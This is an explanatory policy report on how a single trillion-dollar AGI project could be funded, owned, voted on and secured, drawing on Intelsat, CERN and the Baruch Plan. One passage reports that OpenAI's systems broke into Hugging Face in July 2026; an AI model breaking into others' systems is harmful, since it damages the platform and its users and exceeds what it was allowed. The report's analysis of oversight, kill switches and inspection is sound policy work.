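Aschenbrenner argues that AI able to do office work would easily earn back the cost. Employers worldwide pay white-collar workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, so automating even a small part of their work would be worth more than the cluster. In his nearer-term example, Microsoft Office had about 350 million paid subscribers, and if a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would earn about $140 billion a year. The add-on would only have to save an average worker a few hours a month to be worth the price.

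How much automation this would take depends on what the AI's owner could charge. Suppose white-collar wages total $20 trillion, the low end of "tens of trillions". The $355 billion of revenue needed to support the cluster would be 1.8% of that. But customers would not pay an AI company the full wages of the workers it replaced, and competition between developers would push the price down. If AI cost a tenth of those wages, it would have to do about 18% of white-collar work to bring in the same revenue. Other clusters would be competing for the same money. Lee and Greenbaum's baseline scenario has $7.6 trillion of AI investment between 2026 and 2031.

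Anthropic's accounts give Aschenbrenner's argument some support. Its revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At the later rate, $195 billion of computing a year would bring in about $400 billion. But Anthropic had more demand than it could serve during this period, which kept its machines busy and its prices up. The company warns that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

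A government could pay for the cluster without expecting any revenue. Aschenbrenner thinks national security could justify a state project even if nothing else did. He notes that the United States borrowed over 60% of its GDP during the Second World War, equivalent to more than $17 trillion today. A trillion-dollar cluster would cost a small fraction of that, and the members of an international project could share the cost.

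## Who would own and run a single project?

In most published designs, governments would jointly own a single project and leave the technical work to specialists. Under the most detailed voting plan, the United States could decide routine questions alone but would usually need allies for the most important ones. The people who run the machines and hold the model weights might still be able to act without the owners' permission, and none of the designs has a proven way to stop them.

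Four designs are detailed enough to compare. Hausenloy and colleagues would ban advanced AI work everywhere except in one secure facility. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, drafts a treaty for an investor-owned project modelled on Intelsat, the treaty organisation that ran international communications satellites. MacAskill calls his plan work in progress. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes a European laboratory named after the particle-physics centre near Geneva. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposed a worldwide civilian project in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*.

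| | Multinational AGI Consortium | MacAskill's plan | European "CERN for AI" | Brundage's plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Members** | Any state that signs | Nine founding countries, then other countries and large companies | EU and European Economic Area states, UK, Switzerland and Canada, with partial members later | A small coalition of companies and countries that grows |
| **Money** | Member states, no budget given | Members buy shares | €30–35 billion over three years, from the EU, governments and companies | Pooled by members, no budget given |
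| **Votes** | No rule given | By shareholding | Partly by investment | Left open |
| **Frontier work outside** | Banned | Only with permission | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Staff** | Vetted scientists under close monitoring | One or more AI companies under contract | Its own teams and outside research partners | Experts from competing companies |
| **Security** | A site cut off from the internet | Encrypted weights, split among the founders | Two tiers, with sensitive work in-house | The highest grade of weight protection before any scaling up |
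| **Results** | Shared among members | Profits by shareholding, with some shares reserved for outsiders | Open, licensed or kept in-house, depending on the danger | Worldwide access, often to weaker versions |

### What the designs disagree about

The proposals differ most in what they would allow outside the project. Hausenloy and colleagues would have member states order cloud companies to block training runs above a set size. Members would also restrict exports of AI chips and might keep a directory of where the chips are. MacAskill would let a member train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project if the project approved and the member accepted checks that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. That limit is about 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4, but the 27-million-chip system that Berg and Ho described could do that much computation in about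 12 hours.

Brundage hopes the project would get so far ahead that a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety. The project would then be the only one able to build frontier AI, although he does not ask for a ban on others building it. The European laboratory would have no such lead and no exclusive right to build frontier AI. It would spend about €25 billion on data centres in its first three years, roughly the estimated cost of the Abilene site today, so it would be one more competitor at or near the frontier.

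MacAskill's plan is the only one that shows how members might divide a trillion-dollar bill. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders 15% between them, and later investors up to 23%. The remaining 10% is reserved for countries that follow the rules. If those countries paid nothing and the others paid in proportion to their shares, the United States would owe about $578 billion, the other eight founders an average of about $21 billion each, and later investors about $256 billion. MacAskill wants the project's training runs to be three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. He expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and doubts that governments would put $10 trillion into one project, so he wants the project to start soon.

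The designs differ in how strictly they would restrict staff to protect secrets. Scientists at the consortium would work in separate compartments, submit to monitoring of their private lives, risk prison for leaks and accept limits on later jobs. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that this conflicts with open membership, so they would let many countries join the ban but few people see the research. Brundage would test a milder form of separation, in which staff know only some of the project's methods, so that a defector could not take everything to a rival. He worries that too much separation would make the project impossible for outsiders to trust.

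The European plan depends more on hiring quickly. It calls for a joint undertaking, a type of EU body for public-private research, because such a body can set its own pay and start fast. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking for supercomputers, began work ten months after the EU proposed it. But it had only 36 staff after missing its recruitment target in 2023, and the Centre for Future Generations notes that EuroHPC had imposed restrictive hiring rules on itself.

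### CERN as a model

CERN's members jointly pay for particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone, and their scientists share the machines. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council. Members commit to funding CERN for at least seven years, after which they can in theory withdraw. Some countries take part as associate members or observers instead.

These arrangements work partly because they produce knowledge about particles, which has little direct military or commercial value. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Members lose almost nothing by publishing. The best-known exception is the World Wide Web, which began at CERN in 1989 as a way for physicists to share information. CERN gave it away, and companies elsewhere made most of the money from it. An AI project that published its best model weights would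 give outsiders what its members had paid for, along with any dangerous abilities the model had.

Petropoulos and colleagues therefore keep CERN's name and shared facilities but change much of the rest. Their project would release models openly at first, license more dangerous ones to selected companies, and run the most dangerous ones itself. They take its research structure mainly from ARPA, the US defence research agency now called DARPA, which gives programme directors unusual freedom. They reject CERN's legal form because negotiating a new intergovernmental treaty would take too long.

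Petropoulos and colleagues would also replace the rule of one country, one vote. Political representatives of the member countries would sit on the board, with votes partly weighted by investment, and the European Commission might have a tie-breaking seat. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, and some might also need a supermajority of the founding members. The board would appoint the executive director, who could hire and dismiss the other leaders but would need the board's consent to add layers of management. Petropoulos and colleagues want to keep politicians out of daily decisions because countries might otherwise steer money to their own industries.

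Brundage uses the CERN name for something closer to a merger of the world's leading AI efforts. He leaves the voting rules open but warns that a country or company with a secret AI project could join, vote for delays and use the time to catch up. He suggests letting randomly chosen people make some decisions, since they would have no rival project to protect.

### Intelsat as a model

Intelsat is a closer match because satellites were both profitable and strategically important. In the early 1960s, the United States had the technology to build a global satellite system alone. It invited other countries to join largely because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The founding agreement, reprinted in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial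 Communications Satellite System* (1966), came into force in August 1964.

Members paid shares of an estimated $200 million, and owned the satellites jointly and voted in the same proportions. The United States had 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, probably by swapping two digits, because the treaty's list adds up to 100% only with 61.0%.) New members would reduce everyone's share, but the treaty limited newcomers to 17% in total, so the American share could not fall below 50.6% (83% of 61.0%).

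With more than half the votes, the United States could win any ordinary vote, although a meeting needed other members with at least 8.5 votes to be present. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and satellite launches, had a stricter rule:

votes in favour ≥ votes of the largest member + 12.5

At the start, this meant 73.5 votes. The United States could not reach that total even with the 8.5 votes of Canada, Australia and Japan, so it needed some European support. If members could not agree on certain budgets, contracts, launches or the type of satellite within 60 days, the required margin dropped to 8.5, and the support of those three allies was enough. European members could therefore delay the United States on these matters but could not block it permanently.

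Permanent agreements replaced these rules in 1973. They capped the American share of votes at 40% and phased out the American company Comsat as manager of the satellites by 1979. American negotiators had expected to lose influence later and accepted this in return for control over the early decisions. MacAskill copies this idea by proposing a temporary treaty, which members would have to replace within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

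That bargain may be much harder to repeat with AGI. Everyone in 1964 expected Europe to catch up in satellites, so the United States had a reason to settle later terms in advance. A country that controlled the first AGI might pull further ahead and have little reason to give up votes when the temporary treaty ended. Forethought concedes that the United States might be less willing to make such a bargain if it expected its lead to grow.

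The Intelsat analogy has other weak points. Comsat raised $200 million from investors, about $2 billion in today's money, and a trillion-dollar cluster would cost 500 times as much. Armed forces had their own satellites and could leave Intelsat to commercial users, whereas one AGI system might serve both military and commercial users. Intelsat also needed ground stations to reach customers, and each country controlled the stations on its territory. A country that only used AI through the internet would have nothing comparable to withhold.

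Some countries would have more leverage than Intelsat's members did. American companies depend on chips made in Taiwan and on Dutch machines for printing them, whereas the United States needed no foreign technology to build satellites. Forethought thinks this leverage could get allies better terms but also slow the negotiations.

Intelsat shows that allies will join a project dominated by one country, but it is weaker evidence that they can restrain that country. Members made most decisions unanimously, which could mean that the United States compromised or that the others saw no point in objecting. Even after the cap on its votes, the United States could apply pressure in other ways. Before Intelsat became a private company in 2001, a bill described in a US Senate report proposed denying it direct access to the American market until it privatised.

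### Counting votes in MacAskill's plan

MacAskill's proposed founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later.

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes, and major ones two-thirds. In the main text of the plan, major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but MacAskill's draft treaty omits this condition. The table shows how much the condition matters, assuming that every share carries a vote, countries buy all of the 23% offered to later investors, and the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes. The last column adds an 80% threshold for comparison.

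| Voting in favour | Share of votes | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Two-thirds and six founders | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States alone | 52% | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| United States and holders of reserved shares | 62% | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| United States and the eight other founders | 67% | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| United States and later investors | 75% | passes | passes | fails | fails |
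| United States, five other founders and later investors | about 84% | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The United States can block any decision. Other countries would need more than a third of the votes to block a major decision it supports by shares alone. The eight founders have only 15%, and later investors and the holders of reserved shares together have 33%, just short of a third. The founders' condition makes blocking far easier, because it lets any four of the eight stop a major decision with about 7.5% of the votes.

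A higher threshold might not help the founders. At 80%, later investors could block a decision with their 23%, but the eight founders still could not. China could get a veto by buying slightly more than 20%. Capping the United States at 40%, as Intelsat eventually did, would end its control of ordinary decisions but still let it block major ones.

The plan has a bigger problem at the beginning, before later investors buy their shares. If only issued shares count, the founders would cast 67 votes, or 77 if the reserved shares vote as well. The United States would have 52 of them, more than two-thirds in either case, so it could make every major decision alone under the draft treaty. This would continue if companies bought all the remaining shares, because companies get no votes. MacAskill doesn't say whether unsold and non-voting shares count towards the total. If they do, the United States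 would at first need support from nearly all the other founders.

Intelsat's rule avoids this problem because it always required a fixed margin of votes beyond the largest member's own. MacAskill could adopt that rule or restore the founders' condition to the treaty.

The list of major decisions matters as much as the voting arithmetic. It includes which company builds the AI, what values the AI should follow, and when to deploy a model or release its weights, but not budgets or individual training runs. Members would need a supermajority to agree a safety policy for development, and that policy might limit training runs, but the United States could otherwise approve the runs alone. In Intelsat, by contrast, its allies had a formal say over both spending and launches. The draft also doesn't define deployment, so a government could argue that using a new model inside the project to speed up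 AI research is not deployment and needs no wider approval.

### One company or one government

A single company would have a simpler structure. Its shareholders would elect a board, and the board would appoint a chief executive, who could act without consulting governments except where the law required it. Foreigners could buy shares, which would entitle them to part of the profits but would not stop the home government from regulating or seizing the company. The company would also have no power to forbid competitors.

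A government could fund the project without shareholders and restrict competitors at home, but not abroad. MacAskill expects a shared project to be more bureaucratic than an American one and perhaps harder to keep secure, and to give any one country less power. The two would differ less than they seem to on ordinary decisions, because the United States would decide them in either case. The other members of a shared project would pay part of the cost and get a share of the profits and a formal say on the listed major decisions.

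Comsat shows that the forms can be mixed. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half of it and public shareholders owned the rest, and the US president appointed three of its fifteen directors. This private company cast the American votes in Intelsat and managed the satellites for all members.

### Owning the project and running it

Comsat's second role gave it power beyond its voting share. It prepared the budgets, recommended which satellites to build and signed contracts in its own name. The members' committee had to approve contracts above $500,000, but it chose among proposals that Comsat had already evaluated. Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed. The treaty required members to recognise its earlier contracts, so the first allies to sign became part-owners of a satellite they had not chosen.

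A company running an AGI project would probably have a greater advantage over its owners. Its engineers would write the training code, see new abilities first and decide what to report, and the owners couldn't vote on abilities they hadn't been told about. Brundage wants clear records of who can change a model's behaviour, protection for whistleblowers, and the removal of leaders when a security or integrity failure warrants it. Petropoulos and colleagues would let two independent expert boards audit the laboratory.

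MacAskill adds technical barriers. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder part of what is needed to unlock them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of his plan, suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. To require six founders out of nine, a computer would hide the encryption key, s, in a formula with five random numbers:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

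Each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and reveal s, while five reveal nothing about s. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number.) The United States could not unlock a stored model by itself, however many shares it owned.

This protects the weights in storage but does much less once the model is running. Chips normally need readable weights to train a model or answer questions, so an operator with enough access to the machines might copy them. Some chips have protected areas that are harder to steal from, but according to Brundage these are too small for a full-size model. The founders would rely on the security of the data centre and the honesty of its staff.

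MacAskill would also put half the project's computing in the United States and half in other founding countries, and give every founder's leaders access to kill switches. He does not specify whether one founder could use them alone. If so, New Zealand could halt a trillion-dollar project despite having too few votes to control its decisions. Requiring several founders to agree would reduce the risk of misuse but slow the response in an emergency. Engineers with physical control of a site might disconnect its switch before anyone used it.

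He suspects that the United States would reject the switches. As a fallback, he suggests that each founder own part of the chips and be able to destroy its share if others broke the agreement. If the other founders destroyed their half of a trillion-dollar cluster with 23 gigawatts of IT power, the United States would still have 11.5 gigawatts, about nine times as much as Colossus 2 has today. The United States might also have a working copy of the weights.

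Dividing the chips between countries does not settle who runs the software that connects them. Google's syncer, for example, is a central program that merges the updates from each site. MacAskill does not say which country would host such a program or which staff would run it. Those staff could leave a founder's data centres out of the training run without changing its shares or votes.

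## Would rival states and companies agree to one?

Rival states and companies are unlikely to agree to a single project while the United States believes it is well ahead. American officials say they intend to stay ahead, and the US–China talks that began in 2026 deal with accidents and military use, not joint development. A serious accident or a much closer race could change this. Governments are more likely to agree first to an agency that inspects AI developers, because it would require less of everyone.

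### What each party would give up

The United States would give up the most. American companies own the largest known AI data centres, and the US government restricts exports of the best American-designed chips. By joining an international project, the country would trade a good chance of winning alone for a fixed share of the result. It would gain its partners' money, a more secure supply of foreign chips and equipment, and less pressure to cut corners.

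China would have to stop its own frontier work and admit inspectors. In return, it would gain computing power that it can't now buy and a share in a technology it might otherwise not control. But the United States would have written most of the project's rules. If the other members later outvoted or expelled China, it would have fallen further behind in the meantime.

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply chips or the machines that make them. Their companies now sell to many competing buyers, but a single project would be one customer with the power to push prices down. These countries would have the most leverage before the project has its chips, and would keep some afterwards because the chips need replacing every few years.

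Countries far behind in AI would lose little by agreeing, since they have no frontier projects to close. They would mainly give up the right to host large training runs for outsiders, which matters to any country that hopes to rent out data centres. A promise of profits or access might persuade them, but they can't create the project without the leading states.

Companies that joined a single project would lose their independence, and their owners would lose the chance of enormous profits. Investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion when it listed in November 2026, so buying it alone would cost twice as much as a trillion-dollar cluster. Members of a merged project would at least no longer have to fear losing to less careful competitors. But companies would struggle to arrange a merger by themselves, because competitors who agree to stop competing can break antitrust law.

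### When the leader would join

A simple game shows when a deal could work. Suppose a leader and a rival are racing to build superintelligence, and the prize is worth 100 points. The leader has a 75% chance of winning the race, but would get only 60% of the prize in a joint project. Each side would lose 100 points in a disaster, which has a 30% chance of happening in a race and a 5% chance in a joint project.

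Either side might also sign the deal and keep racing in secret. Suppose secret racing raises the leader's chance of winning to 90%, or the rival's to 70%, and makes the chance of disaster 20%. The table gives each side's expected points, with the leader's first. All these numbers are invented.

| | Rival keeps the deal | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leader keeps the deal** | 55, 35 | 10, 50 |
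| **Leader races** | 70, −10 | 45, −5 |

The leader prefers a deal that both sides keep (55 points) to an open race (45). More generally, it prefers the deal if:

(danger of race − danger of project) × cost of disaster > (chance of winning − share in project) × value of winning

In this example, the left side is 25 and the right side is 15, so the leader would join. If the leader thought the race had only a 15% chance of ending in disaster, the left side would fall to 10 and the leader would stay out. The rival's choice is much easier, because joining is less dangerous than racing and gives it a bigger share (40%) than it could expect from racing (25%).

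Even if both sides prefer the deal to a race, each does better by cheating if the other keeps it. The leader would get 70 points instead of 55, and the rival 50 instead of 35. A side that expects the other to cheat also does better by racing. Without inspections, both would therefore race and end up worse off than if they had kept the deal.

If inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, and the deal then collapses into an open race, the leader's expected score from cheating is 70(1 − q) + 45q, which is less than 55 only if q is above 60%. The rival's is 50(1 − q) − 5q, which is less than 35 once q is above about 27%. The leader is harder to deter because it would do fairly well in an open race anyway. In this game, the leader therefore needs closer inspection than the rival, although governments that lead tend to worry about inspecting their rivals.

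American officials currently put a high value on leading in AI. "Whoever wins SI wins," Donald Trump told reporters in November (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). SI is short for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that not being first increases the risks, "particularly from our adversaries" (AFP, *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force*, 2026).

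Clayton's view is a problem for any joint project. The game assumes that racing is dangerous for both sides, whoever wins. If most of the danger comes from an adversary winning, sharing the lead makes the United States less safe, and a larger share of the project won't compensate for that. American leaders would probably change their minds only if they saw their own country's AI as a serious threat. In July 2026, OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AFP reports that this and later incidents increased lawmakers' fears about AI, but Trump still opposed tighter regulation.

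### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent is the 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. A committee led by two senior US officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards and run the dangerous plants itself. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs.

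The committee, whose most influential scientist was Robert Oppenheimer, did not think inspections alone would work. Inspectors would have to guess each country's intentions if countries could legally run plants capable of making bomb material. If only the authority could run such plants, any other plant would be proof of cheating. The authority also needed to do its own research. Otherwise, according to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, it would not know enough to recognise new threats.

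Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The original plan relied mainly on openness and cooperation. Baruch had made it tougher by adding punishment for violators, which he said no country should be able to veto.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing ones before any system of control. It also refused to give up its veto, because the United States and its allies had a majority in the United Nations. Neither side helped build trust. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, and the United States tested two of its own in the Pacific that July.

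In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet support the plan could not pass the Security Council. Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. According to *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), the commission was gone by 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work on "partial measures" in 1957.

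*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the episode for lessons about new technologies. Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical plans can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". A government loses nothing by endorsing a plan that it expects its rival to reject.

The order of the steps would be a problem for AI too, because China would have to stop its own frontier work and admit inspectors while the United States still had the best models and most of the chips. The voting would probably look just as unfair. Under MacAskill's plan, for example, the United States could block any decision, and China could expect to lose many votes to the United States and its allies.

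AI is a harder case in other ways. By 1946 governments had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that a future technology may do no such visible harm before governments have to decide how to control it. Governments also owned the bomb projects, whereas private investors own most frontier AI companies and would expect compensation. Finally, anyone who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as they like, which is impossible with uranium.

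Chips, however, should be easier to control than uranium, which turned out to be common. Their production depends on TSMC and on one Dutch company, ASML, which makes all the most advanced chip-printing machines. A few cooperative governments could record where nearly every new AI chip goes, although millions are already in use.

The Cold War also produced agreements that worked for a while, such as the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit some of their nuclear missiles. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI takes the Baruch Plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity, and the later treaties as evidence that bitter rivals can still cooperate. By 1972 the two sides' arsenals were roughly equal and each could check on the other by satellite. In the game above, a smaller lead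 also makes agreement easier. If the leader's chance of winning fell from 75% to 60%, it would lose nothing by accepting a 60% share, and it would join to avoid even a small danger.

### An American project

The United States could create a national project without asking any other country. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling private companies' computing would give the largest project four to five times the computing it would otherwise have, even without extra spending.

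Nothing the US government has done so far involves pooling. The commission that advised Congress in 2024 asked for contracts and funding for several companies. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he also compared to the Manhattan Project. Under it, the Energy Department is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI for science. Companies take part by agreement and keep their own models and data centres.

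The Super Intelligence Force, announced in October 2026, is even less like a single project. It is a task force and won't act as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Clayton leads it alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new ‘Super Intelligence Force’ on AI* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, which would put the report around the start of February 2027. Its charter calls for better responses to AI incidents under the government's existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

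In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the government and the cloud providers, and Congress to spend trillions on chips and power. He argued that companies could not protect model weights from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command such a powerful weapon. He also thought a government could better decide when to delay a training run for safety.

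Aschenbrenner expected the change to come suddenly, after frightening demonstrations of AI or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading companies. The Hugging Face attack was arguably such a demonstration. AFP describes growing alarm in Washington, much as he predicted, but the government's main response was an accord under which companies police themselves. His deadline of the end of 2028 hasn't passed, but a project due by then would already need laws and money that nobody has proposed.

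Critics of his forecast also point out that electricity, steel and computing were all vital to armies, yet governments mostly left their development to private companies. One reply is that AI differs because the most advanced models need huge clusters, which a government can find and control. This reply is much stronger if reaching the frontier requires a trillion-dollar cluster than if a company can do it for a few billion dollars.

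### Forcing companies to pool their computing

The US government could try to use the Defense Production Act to force companies into a project. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Grantham-Philips reports in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that some experts said using the act this way would be unprecedented and could lead to lawsuits.

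The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders first, make companies accept contracts, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities". But presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, as Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). Rozenshtein thinks the government's case gets weaker as its demands move away from priority access to products a company already sells.

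By that reasoning, the government could probably make Amazon serve a national project before its other cloud customers. To take most of Amazon's chips for years, it would need the allocation power, which is broadly worded but has hardly been tested in court. An order for OpenAI and Anthropic to build a model together would be even harder to defend, because neither company makes such a product. Courts have also become more sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague laws. When Rozenshtein wrote, the Act was due to expire in September 2026, so any later use depends on Congress renewing it.

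The government might not need to win in court. Rozenshtein notes that a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behaviour, especially since refusing an order under the Act can be a crime. A "voluntary" merger of the kind Aschenbrenner predicted could happen this way. The government could also avoid the problem by buying its own chips. The Act allows loans, loan guarantees and direct purchases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, but Congress would have to provide the money.

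### Public ownership

Some politicians want the public to own AI companies, though not necessarily to merge them. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for the government to own 50% of the large ones. According to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump administration officials have reportedly held early talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or a cut of the profits. Companies partly owned by the government could keep competing, but a government with half the shares in every large developer could use its votes to make them cooperate. Sanders' plan could therefore lead to a single project, even though that isn't its purpose.

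In the same article, Adam Thierer argues against every form of government ownership, including minority stakes. He writes that competition between companies shows which ideas work, whereas a government that owned AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical methods to support. He also fears that government control of an information technology would threaten free speech. He would rather deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulation.

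Aschenbrenner accepts part of this. He says he almost never favours heavy government involvement in technology, and he expects private companies to develop civilian uses after a dangerous early period, as Boeing did after building bombers. But he thinks regulation would be too slow if AI began improving within weeks. His argument and Thierer's depend on different expectations about how fast AI will advance. Thierer's case is strong if AI develops like earlier information technology, but weaker if one company could suddenly gain a decisive military advantage.

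### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). But within days Trump said he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews.

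The next exchange took place in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave four aims: to avoid misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and warn each other directly of serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). On 19 November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so its details are hard to check. Trump had also changed his tone, telling Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, as Frudd reports.

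These talks could reduce the risk that one side mistakes an AI accident for an attack, but they have done nothing to share computing or slow development. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department put new limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said the military agreement would not affect competition between the two countries. A single project would require the United States to give China a share of the machines it is trying to keep out of Chinese hands.

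Pressure for stronger measures is growing elsewhere. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that humans might lose control of superintelligence, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to ban it. A ban might be easier to agree on than a joint project, since nobody would have to share ownership of a project or choose who runs it. But Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

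### China's and Europe's proposals

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to help countries coordinate rules and give poorer ones better access to AI. As proposed, it would not take over China's AI companies or build a shared frontier model, so China would give up little by founding it. The United States would have little reason to join a body based in China, but countries far behind in AI might be attracted by the offer of access.

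Europe's plans are closer to a joint laboratory. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" and compared the partnership to CERN. Each gigafactory would have about 100,000 advanced chips. Colossus 2 already has the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100s, so even several gigafactories would not put Europe in the lead. European governments could probably agree on such a project, because it strengthens their own industry and doesn't require any leading company to stop. It would therefore add another developer to the race.

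### Inspectors or a joint laboratory

Many people who want international control of AI prefer an inspection agency modelled on the IAEA. Governments would first agree on "red lines", such as abilities no model may have, and then create an agency to check that developers kept to them. Companies would stay separate and the leader could keep its lead. The heads of the leading American AI developers have called for international oversight, though none has offered to merge his company with the others. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have both mentioned the IAEA as a model.

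*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* draws a similar lesson from 1946, suggesting that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial enforcement. The agency that countries eventually accepted let them keep their sovereignty and, in some cases, their nuclear weapons. The same approach has worked for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries signed a general treaty in 1985 and added binding limits two years later.

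Supporters of a joint laboratory reply that inspection would not end the race. The IAEA didn't stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building tens of thousands of warheads, and the number of countries with nuclear weapons has risen from three in 1957 to nine. Inspections probably did slow the spread, though. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. An AI agency might keep dangerous models away from most countries while the leading countries continued to race.

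The red lines would determine how much of the race continued. If the agency only checked that developers tested their models, developers could still compete to build the most powerful AI as fast as possible. A limit on the size of training runs would slow that competition, but developers would look for ways to get more from the same computing. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity much more easily than they can detect a better training method. Even to count chips, they would need access to sites and sales records, because Epoch AI's data from satellite images and permits covers less than half of the world's AI computing.

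The inspectors would also have to understand the newest models. The Acheson–Lilienthal committee wanted its proposed atomic authority to do research partly so that its inspectors would understand the latest nuclear technology. An AI agency could keep up by hiring experienced researchers or testing models itself, without building the most powerful ones.

A single project with exclusive rights would need inspectors too, because someone would have to check that nobody else was building frontier AI in secret. Governments could therefore start with an agency and add a joint laboratory later if the race still seemed too dangerous. But the IAEA took more than three and a half years to set up, from President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to its founding in July 1957. If an AI agency took as long and computing power at the largest site kept doubling every seven months, that site would have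 about 70 times as much by the time the inspectors started work.

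## Where would it be hosted?

A trillion-dollar cluster would most likely be built in the United States. Only the American and Chinese grids could supply 30 gigawatts without an enormous expansion, and US export controls limit the supply of advanced chips to China. Smaller countries could host parts of a cluster, but each host would gain some power over the project, because its police could enter the site and its utilities could cut off the electricity.

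### Which grids could carry it

Epoch AI compares national electricity supplies with 30 gigawatts, the top of its range for all American AI data centres in late 2027. A trillion-dollar cluster would need about that much power. The last column shows the share of each country's supply that one very large campus would take.

| Country | 30 gigawatts | A 3.3-gigawatt campus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 2.5% | 0.25% |
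| United States | 5% | 0.5% |
| Japan | 25% | 2.5% |
| France | 50% | 5% |
| Britain | 90% | 9% |

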